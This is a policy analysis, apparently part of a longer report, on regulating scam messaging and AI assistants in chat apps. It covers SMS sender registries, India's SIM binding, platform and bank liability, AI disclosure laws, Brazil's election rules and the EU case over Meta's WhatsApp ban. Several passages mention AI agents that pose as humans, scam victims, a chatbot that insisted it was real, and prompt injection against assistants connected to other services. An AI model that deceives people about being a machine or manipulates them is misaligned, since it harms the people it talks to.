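3. If the name isn't registered, the text arrives labelled "Likely-SCAM". IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures*, from the country's telecoms regulator, compares this to an email spam folder.

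The regulator originally planned to block unregistered names after six months, but at the end of 2023 it was still describing labelling rather than blocking. By then nearly 4,000 organisations had registered, up from 198 in October 2022.

IMDA reported that SMS scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, and 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. The 64% figure overstates the registry's effect because the comparison starts at a peak. In December 2021, criminals posing as the bank OCBC stole about S$13.7 million from some 790 customers by text. Banks also stopped putting links in their texts early in 2022, which makes the registry's effect harder to isolate. SMS's share of scam reports fell only from 10% in 2021 as a whole to 8% in the second quarter of 2022.

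The 70% fall is better evidence because total scam cases rose 68% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, which points to a cause specific to SMS. The registry is the obvious candidate, though phone companies had also begun scanning texts for scams in 2022. In 2024, scammers made first contact by SMS in 1,285 cases, according to the Singapore Police Force, or 2.5% of that year's total.

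### Where the scammers went

In 2024, 15,145 scam cases began on messaging apps, up from 12,368 the year before and twelve times the number for SMS. Cases on Telegram nearly doubled. The registry doesn't cover these apps, and many phones show iMessages and RCS messages in the same inbox as ordinary texts, which makes them hard to tell apart. According to The New Paper's *Don't fall prey*, at least 17 people reported fake demands in the name of the Land Transport Authority in December 2024, and more than half of the cases involved iMessage or RCS.

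Registering a sender name can protect it from misuse but may do little to stop scammers from impersonating officials. Since July 2024, Singapore's government agencies have sent 360 million texts under a single name, "gov.sg", and the police know of no scam text from that name. Yet cases of scammers impersonating officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Those scammers mostly use phone calls and WhatsApp.

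All this is consistent with the registry pushing scammers into other channels, but police figures can't show whether individual scammers switched. Telegram's surge came a year after registration became compulsory, and scammers had good reason to prefer chat apps anyway, since a long deception needs a conversation.

### American registration of business numbers

In the United States, phone companies themselves run the registration system for business texting. A company that sends texts by software from an ordinary ten-digit number registers its legal identity, then registers each "campaign" with a description and sample messages. A vetting score affects how many texts the company can send. The big carriers have blocked unregistered texts of this kind since early 2025.

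No public trial or official data series seems to isolate the effect of sender registration. Losses to text scams rose up to 2024, but this is weak evidence either way because registration was still being phased in. Registration applies to businesses that text through software services, not to people texting from phones, so it leaves a gap for anyone with enough SIM cards to pose as many different people. In September 2025, the US Secret Service announced that it had seized more than 300 devices around New York that held about 100,000 SIM cards.

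Registration also identifies the sender but doesn't show who writes the replies. As with WhatsApp's templates, an AI can take over after the first message and send replies that nobody has checked.

### India's plan to tie accounts to a SIM card

A messaging app normally checks a phone number once, by sending it a code. The account then keeps working even if someone removes or cancels the SIM card, or takes the phone abroad without it. India's government thinks this helps fraudsters, especially in "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police officers on video calls and frighten people into sending money. Indians reported 22,151 of these scams in 2026 up to early December.

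On 28 November 2025, the government ordered eight services, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal, to change how accounts work. The Department of Telecommunications' *DOT's directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers* (2025) sets out two requirements:

- The app must work only while the SIM card for the registered number is active and inside the phone.
- Sessions on the web must end at least every six hours, after which the user links the computer again by scanning a code with the phone.

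The order has not taken effect. The government gave the services 90 days to comply, then moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. In April, a minister told parliament that web sessions should end based on risk, not after a fixed period, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Communication Apps Need To Comply With SIM Binding Rules By Dec 31*. But in October, *Govt to enforce SIM binding for WhatsApp, Telegram from Jan 1* (Kumar, 2026) still described six-hour logouts. Apple has updated its iPhone software so that it detects a missing SIM.

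WhatsApp has resisted India's SIM-binding rules. It offered to apply them only to "high-risk users", whom it put at 3% to 4% of its more than 500 million Indian users, or at least 15 million to 20 million people. A government panel refused on 16 November. The panel thought WhatsApp's own risk assessment might miss some threats (Kanchwala, 2026, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government*). Three groups have since asked the government for a similar compromise that would cover only accounts showing signs of misuse (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Limit SIM-binding to risky accounts, groups urge DoT*).

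An industry body representing Meta and Google argues that the order goes beyond the telecoms law behind it and cites a senior lawyer's opinion, according to NewsDrum. *Mandatory SIM-binding*, by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, argues that the constitution requires the least intrusive method that works. It suggests notifying users on their main phone when someone uses their number elsewhere. Telecom operators support the order.

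Another objection to SIM-binding is that it could disrupt ordinary use of messaging apps. *Life, Work, and Connectivity in the Times of SIM-Binding* (Jugiani, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 consumers and 600 small businesses for CUTS International, a consumer research group. About 88% of the consumers used messaging apps on devices without a SIM card, such as laptops, and 86% let relatives use their phone or SIM for messaging. Of the businesses, 47% depended on automated or cloud connections. The survey is good evidence of how people use the apps, but its estimates of disruption are guesses about a rule nobody had experienced, and they assumed a six-hour logout that the government says it has since dropped.

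### Would SIM binding stop scammers?

Nobody can measure the rule's effect before it starts, but scammers would need to hold a working SIM for as long as they used the account. That should hurt the trade in throwaway verifications that the Cambridge researchers tracked, at least for Indian numbers. It should also make some account thefts harder, because a thief who tricks someone into revealing a code wouldn't have the victim's SIM. Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers used a hijacked WhatsApp account to ask the owner's contacts for money.

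A determined group can get around the order. It allows roaming, so a gang in Cambodia can bring in Indian SIM cards and use them there. It covers only Indian numbers, so a gang can also use foreign ones. Police can trace a registered SIM card to a real person, but that person may have sold it for a small fee. Singapore already requires people to register SIM cards, yet police there disrupted more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in six months, over 11,000 of them from a single budget brand.

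SIM binding, like WhatsApp's account bans, would probably do more against cheap bulk fraud than against long scams, which earn enough to cover the cost of keeping a SIM card active.

### Making platforms responsible

Singapore has gone further than most countries in ordering platforms to act. Under its Online Criminal Harms Act, the authorities can issue codes of practice to large services, and "implementation directives" that require a particular fix. In September 2025, they issued Meta a directive on scammers who impersonate officials on Facebook. That November, they ordered Apple and Google to stop iMessage and Google Messages accounts from posing as "gov.sg" and other government bodies.

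The Singapore Police Force credits these measures, among others, for the fall in scams. Its figures for how scammers first contacted victims are the best official test available:

| First contact | Jan–June 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 8,358 | 4,731 | 4,636 |
| Social media | 7,726 | 5,883 | 4,488 |
| Phone calls | 2,763 | 3,206 | 1,631 |
| Online shopping platforms | 2,922 | 1,857 | 1,890 |
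| All scams, including other channels | 26,563 | 19,644 | 16,821 |

The 2024 figures for individual channels come from ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). Cases on messaging apps fell by 43% in the year before the directives and by only 2% in the year that included them. The 43% fall fits better with the June 2024 codes of practice, which began to apply during that period, than with the directives. But scams were also falling across several channels, and police were freezing accounts and blocking websites.

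In the first half of 2026, scam cases fell by 14.4% overall and by 14.1% on the services that the Act designates. The police present the fall on designated services as a sign that platform safeguards matter, but cases elsewhere fell at least as fast, so the comparison gives no reason to credit the platform rules in particular. The rules may still have helped, because scammers blocked on one service could have moved to another and kept the number of cases there up.

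The directives to Apple and Google were also narrow. Scammers on iMessage have been posing as courier companies, sending messages about a failed delivery with a link to a fake payment page. Since 24 June 2026, people in Singapore have reported at least 251 such cases, with losses of more than S$1.2 million. In August, the government responded with a broader code for iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet. It has also proposed fines of up to S$10 million for platforms that don't comply.

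Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, creates general duties to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. The government intends it to cover banks, phone companies and digital platforms, including direct messaging services. A company that breaches these duties can face fines of around A$50 million or more, and victims can seek compensation from it. But the duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, and the details depend on codes written for each industry.

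Australians' reported scam losses fell by about 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before the framework became law. Anyone who credits the framework with a later decline will have to show that losses fell faster than before.

### Making banks pay

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

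In the rule's first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule. That is an improvement for victims, since banks returned about 62% of such losses in 2023 under a voluntary scheme, but reimbursement is also the outcome the rule most directly controls.

It is less clear whether the rule prevents scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to these scams rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, to £257.5 million, driven by investment scams. Losses might have been higher without the rule, or it may have made little difference, and national totals can't show which.

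Messaging companies pay nothing under the British rule, although UK Finance says that most of these scams start online. The rule also misses much of the romance-baiting described earlier. It covers only transfers to an account that someone else controls, so it doesn't protect a victim who first moves money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and then to a fake trading platform.

Liability rules have one advantage for dealing with AI agents, which is that a victim can claim without anyone having to prove whether a trafficked worker or a language model wrote the messages.

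### Laws that require an AI to identify itself

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not this duty. The only extra time they gave under Article 50 was for systems already on the market to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-made content. Companies that break the chatbot rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

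California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bans deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot aren't liable under it. The law was written with social networks in mind and applies to public-facing websites and apps, so it's debatable whether it covers private chats. It wouldn't cover a bot that pretends to be someone's friend without trying to sell them something or influence their vote.

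A second California law has covered that case since January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must give a clear notice that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know that a user is a child, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation.

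A single notice did not protect Thongbue Wongbandue, whose chatbot also insisted that it was real. An adult in his position would still not be entitled to the repeated reminders. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI when asked would have addressed his case more directly than a banner.

### Does an AI label weaken persuasion?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), tested the effect of AI labels on 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that an AI wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The messages moved support by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly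 change how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

That makes sense if people judge an argument by its contents, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades through content. A label also doesn't show which claims are false. But participants read a single message that researchers showed them, so the experiment couldn't test whether a label makes people less willing to start a conversation.

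A field experiment suggests that AI disclosure can change how people respond. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. A voice bot sold as well as skilled staff when it didn't reveal that it was a bot, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80% and led customers to hang up sooner. People's attitudes to AI have surely changed since, and the results may not carry over from phone calls to chats.

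The two results are compatible because a label at the start gives people a reason to leave, but a label on an argument they have already read comes too late for that. Disclosure should therefore matter most for agents that write first, where its main drawback for the sender is that fewer people reply. It should matter much less for an assistant that a user chose to open, since that person already knows it is an AI. The co-founder of Convos thought that some voters reply more readily to a declared AI, so disclosure could either raise or lower replies to political texts. A campaign could find out by randomly varying its opening message.

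### Brazil's ban on bulk political messages

In December 2019, after accusations of mass WhatsApp messaging in the 2018 election, Brazil's electoral court banned campaigns from sending bulk instant messages to people who hadn't agreed to receive them. It also banned them from using sending tools that the app's own company doesn't provide. In 2021, the court dismissed the case against Jair Bolsonaro over the 2018 messages for lack of evidence, but it warned that candidates who used mass messaging to spread disinformation could lose office in future.

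The court and WhatsApp set up a form for reporting bulk senders during the 2020 local elections. WhatsApp banned about a thousand accounts based on several thousand reports. These figures don't measure how many bulk messages still arrived. In most of these cases, the penalty was the loss of an account that costs about a dollar to replace.

The court added rules on AI in 2024. Campaigns must label AI-made content and may not use deepfakes or have a chatbot pretend to be the candidate or any other real person. For 2026, the court also banned publishing new AI-made content that shows candidates between 72 hours before the vote and 24 hours after, and prohibited AI companies from letting their systems recommend candidates, even to users who ask. The last rule is unusual because it restricts what an assistant may tell its own user.

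Brazilians voted under these rules in October 2026. Counts of court orders and account bans include only the violations that somebody noticed, which may be few in private chats. Donated chats from before and after the campaign would give a better measure, but the existing donation tool leaves out one-to-one chats.

### Which agents the rules reach

| Rule | Third-party assistant | Delegated agent | Undisclosed agent |
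|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's SMS registry | Yes, if it texts under a name | No, because it uses a personal number | Only if it texts under a name |
| US business number registration | Yes, if it texts from a business number | No | Only if it uses a business texting service |
| India's SIM binding | Unclear | Yes; it could interrupt agents on linked computers | Yes, with an Indian number |
| Singapore's platform duties | Through the platform | Through the platform | Through the platform, if it detects the account |
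| UK reimbursement | Pays the victim of a scam, whoever wrote the messages | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Arguably, if it replies without its user's approval | Yes in law, but a criminal can ignore it |
| California's bot law | Only if it deceives people to sell or to win votes | The same | The same |
| Brazil's bulk messaging ban | Yes, in a campaign | Yes, in a campaign | Yes, if the court can find who runs it |

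It is unclear how India's rule applies to third-party assistants, because a number on WhatsApp's business interface runs on a server, with no phone to hold a SIM card. The rule would be an odd way to control delegated agents. If OpenClaw were linked to someone's WhatsApp account, it would stop whenever the session expired, until the user scanned a code to restart it, and the people receiving its messages would be no better informed.

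Disclosure law is also awkward to apply to agents that send messages on a user's behalf. If ChatGPT drafts a text and the user approves it, the user is the sender, and few people would expect a label. If the user lets ChatGPT send texts without approval, the user's friend is talking to an AI under the user's name. Article 50 of the AI Act puts the duty to disclose on the company that builds the system, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. So if the duty applies here, the company would have to include a notice in the messages its agent sends, such as a line saying that an assistant is replying.

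People most want AI disclosure rules to stop undisclosed agents, but this is where the rules work worst. A romance scammer already breaks fraud laws, which carry heavier penalties than a missing label, so a disclosure rule does little to deter them. The rules help by getting legitimate companies to label their agents. Once most do, a platform or court can treat an unlabelled agent as suspicious, provided it can tell that an AI runs the account.

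## May a platform shut rival AI assistants out?

Meta currently can't shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp in Europe. It banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface in October 2025, and in June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to readmit them free of charge while an antitrust investigation continues. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and Türkiye have also intervened, but the ban remains in force elsewhere. The case is about competition, and Meta does not seem to have defended the ban as a way to protect users. The ban would have been a poorly targeted safety measure, because it removed companies that Meta could identify but left Meta's own assistant and the accounts that pass for people.

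### How Meta closed WhatsApp and partly reopened it

Meta opened the interface to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, lists the assistants that followed: Spain's Luzia in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, delivering their replies was free.

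On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban chatbots from companies whose main product was AI. An airline could still have an AI answer questions about baggage. 9to5Mac reported that Meta kept the right to decide "in its sole discretion" who counted as an AI provider. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. Meta said that chatbots had burdened its system with extra messages and needed a kind of support it wasn't ready to give, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*.

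Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 25 November it widened that case to include the ban. In December it imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply until an investigation ends. The European Commission opened a case on 4 December, excluding Italy to avoid overlap, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*. In January, Brazil's authority, CADE, suspended the ban there and set fines of R$250,000 a day, according to PPC Land (2026). In Brazil, 99% of smartphone owners have WhatsApp installed.

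The Commission sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. Meta then replaced the ban with a fee, first in Italy and, from March, in the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Meta charged between €0.0490 and €0.1323 for each message an assistant delivered, depending on the user's country.

For a person who gets ten replies a day, or about 300 a month, the assistant's maker would pay Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month, before the cost of running the model. Meta charged for each message separately, so an answer split into three messages cost three times as much.

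On 15 April, the Commission sent further objections, arguing that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy. Meta offered a free month from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

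### The Commission's reasoning

To impose interim measures, the Commission has to show an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. Before the WhatsApp decision, it had used this power only once under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It published the full text of the WhatsApp decision on 20 October 2026.

The Commission found that Meta appears to have dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. People use the app their friends use, which makes it hard for them to leave and hard for a new app to attract them. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the argument, this makes WhatsApp an important way for other services to reach people.

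The harder legal question was whether Meta had to share its interface. A dominant company can usually refuse to share what it built for its own use unless rivals can't do without it. The EU's Court of Justice set that test in 1998, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. In February 2025, the Court relaxed the test for platforms that a company develops for others to use, in a case about Google keeping a car-charging app off Android Auto, its in-car system.

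The Commission put WhatsApp's business interface in this newer category and concluded that "access does not need to be indispensable". This matters because ChatGPT has its own app and website, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it needs WhatsApp to reach people. Schrepel, a legal scholar, analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the Android Auto judgment. Steptoe, writing before the full text came out, expected the final case to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp. If the courts take that view, Meta has a strong defence.

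Companies in access cases usually argue that a duty to share discourages investment. The Commission answered that Meta could no longer make that argument because it had already decided to invest and to grant access. A practical objection to this reasoning is that another company might decide never to open an interface, or to open it only to a few partners.

The Commission argued that the harm could be irreparable because the market for assistants is still forming and smaller companies can still challenge large ones. Companies that reach people early gain users and data, and a ruling several years later might not undo that advantage. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the market could tip before the investigation finished, as other digital markets had. This is a forecast, and neither the remarks nor the Commission's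 announcement included the number of people who had used rival assistants on WhatsApp. In 2001, an EU court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months, partly because it did not think the harm was irreparable.

### Meta's objections

Meta argued that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three points, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

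Meta's argument that chatbots strain its system is plausible, since a chatbot can exchange far more messages with a person than a shop does. But Meta has published no figures that show the strain, and it offered free access itself in May, which suggests its system could handle the load for at least a month. If volume were the problem, Meta could cap messages or charge what they cost to deliver. Ribera said the order required no new engineering, only a return to what Meta had been doing.

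Meta publicly objected that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). OpenAI can afford to pay, but the complaints that started the case came from smaller companies, including the maker of Poke and the French startup Agentik, as GDN Online reported.

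The point about subsidy was weak in June, when AI assistants got the same free replies as every other European business. It is stronger now because, since 1 October, a European shop pays for replies beyond its monthly allowance, while an AI company pays for none. The Commission has not said what fee would be lawful, and Schrepel found no earlier order of this kind that set the price at zero.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The order stays in force unless the Court suspends it.

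### What assistants pay now

The terms now differ by country:

| Where the user is | What the authority did | What an assistant pays to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Interim measures in December 2025; the Commission's order since June 2026 | A fee from 16 February to 12 May 2026, nothing since |
| Rest of the European Economic Area | The Commission's order of June 2026 | A fee from 11 March to 12 May 2026, nothing since |
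| Brazil | CADE suspended the ban in January 2026 | A fee since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Interim measure decided in May 2026 | Nothing since assistants gained access on 15 October 2026 |
| Elsewhere | No order that Meta recognises | Not allowed |

The Turkish order may explain why access is free in Turkey. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) says Meta must not make it harder for assistants to operate, in practice or economically, which seems to leave little room for a high fee.

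Meta is formally complying in Europe. There seems to be no public count of how many assistants have returned or how many people use them, so it is too early to say whether free access has helped competition much.

### Did safety come into it?

Safety seems to have played almost no part in Meta's ban. The company's stated reasons were message volume and the cost of support, and none of the three arguments that MLex lists is about protecting users.

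The nearest thing to a safety case came from outside the company, from Dario Betti, who heads the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, an industry body. He read the ban as a sign that WhatsApp no longer wanted "unvetted, freeform AI speaking on the platform's behalf". That would be a reasonable concern, but the ban didn't match it, because a business could still let a language model write free text to its customers as long as AI was not its main product. The ban allowed a shopping bot that quietly favoured sponsored goods but excluded an assistant that helped someone with their homework.

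The switch to a fee also counts against a safety motive, because charging outside assistants 13 cents a message would not make them safer.

Meta could have tried to defend its ban on safety grounds. In the Android Auto judgment, the Court accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would compromise the integrity of its platform or the security of its users. Meta would have needed evidence that rival assistants posed such a risk, and probably also an explanation of why only a ban would deal with it.

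### What a ban protects users from

The evidence on the four harms suggests that Meta's ban would have done little to protect people, whether or not Meta meant it to. The ban doesn't affect the accounts most scammers use, the rumours people forward or the political texts campaigns send by SMS.

A ban could do more to reduce manipulation, because an assistant can exploit even someone who chose to talk to it. But the best-documented case in a messaging app involved a character that Meta created, and the ban left Meta's own assistants in place. If those are the only assistants in WhatsApp, a user who dislikes how they behave can't switch without leaving the app.

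A ban might also push some people towards a riskier kind of agent. Someone who wants an AI in WhatsApp could break the app's rules by linking OpenClaw to their account, which would expose all their chats rather than only what they choose to send an assistant. Nobody has measured how many people would do this, but probably few would, since most could open the ChatGPT app instead.

Meta has a better argument on privacy. It says that even Meta cannot read conversations in its Incognito Chat, launched in May 2026, whereas a rival on the business interface can read what its users write. But people who open ChatGPT in its own app expose the same information to OpenAI, so the ban protects them only if they switch to Meta AI and use Incognito Chat. Platforms' own assistants bring privacy problems too. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, describes how these assistants challenge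 the protection that encrypted messaging apps advertise.

Sealing a chat also makes abuse harder to notice. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the problem as "cannot read, cannot moderate", although automated checks can still run inside the sealed system. In the Poipet case, by contrast, OpenAI could read what the scammers typed.

### The case for a gatekeeper

Letting a platform control which assistants can connect has advantages, because the platform can cut off a harmful one for all its users at once. Users may also assume that Meta has checked any assistant they find in WhatsApp, so it would be better if someone had checked it.

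The stakes are higher for AI assistants than for ordinary business bots because assistants connect to many other services. Poke, for example, works with Gmail, Outlook, GitHub and the Oura health ring, according to AppleInsider. Prompt injection against such an assistant could do damage well beyond the chat. A platform could require a security review before letting one reach millions of people, which makes more sense than banning it after a scandal.

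Meta sells a competing assistant, which gives it a reason to find fault with rivals and overlook its own product's failings. Ribera suggested that it wanted to use WhatsApp's reach to favour Meta AI. Under the October 2025 terms, Meta also decided alone who counted as an AI provider. A vetting system needs published criteria and independent appeals so that outsiders can tell safety decisions from commercial ones.

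### Apple's approach

Apple approves assistants one at a time. According to its maker, Poke was the only AI agent with Apple's approval in June 2026, when the Commission ordered Meta to readmit all its rivals in Europe.

Case-by-case approval lets Apple examine each assistant before it reaches users, and a mistake in one review affects only one product. But the process also keeps out nearly all assistants, and Apple, like Meta, has its own assistant to protect. Apple doesn't seem to have published the tests that Poke passed.

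Poke got through platform review with a feature that lets the assistant negotiate its price with users. Its help page tells them to keep chatting until they agree. An AI that has read someone's emails may know quite a lot about what that person can afford. The negotiation is open, so it isn't manipulation in itself, but a careful reviewer would want to test it on people who are lonely or confused, and a platform's approval is less useful if its review doesn't cover such risks.

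### Conditions short of a ban

WhatsApp already sets conditions for businesses. Its messaging policy requires them to restrict messages by legal age where the law demands it, and forbids them to share information from one customer's chat with another, according to WhatsApp. It could add conditions for assistants without excluding them:

| Condition | What WhatsApp does now | What it would help with | What it would miss |
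|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity for every assistant's maker | Verification is one way to get higher sending limits | Tracing a harmful assistant and cutting it off | Anything a well-known company does |
| Replies only after the user writes | Free text only within 24 hours; templates at any time | Unsolicited persuasion and pleas to come back | Pressure during a conversation |
| A cap on replies per user | Daily limits don't cover open conversations | Strain on Meta's system, and perhaps compulsive use | A single harmful reply |
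| Behaviour tests before admission and after major updates | No published test | Manipulation | Behaviour that the tests don't provoke |

The second condition would be the easiest to add. Meta could stop assistants from sending marketing templates, so that they never restart a conversation the user has let drop. This would also prevent honest assistants from sending some useful reminders, unless users could ask for those individually.

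The tests would help most against manipulation, where current rules are weakest. A startup could afford something like the goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps, and an outside auditor could run it on Meta AI as well. Unless Meta AI is audited too, the conditions could become another way to burden rivals.

A cap or a fee that covered only the cost of delivery would address Meta's complaint about strain without pricing out small companies. The Commission's order requires Meta to keep its old terms in Europe for now, so Meta probably can't impose new conditions there on its own. It could offer them in a settlement, and the Commission could accept them if they applied equally to Meta AI.
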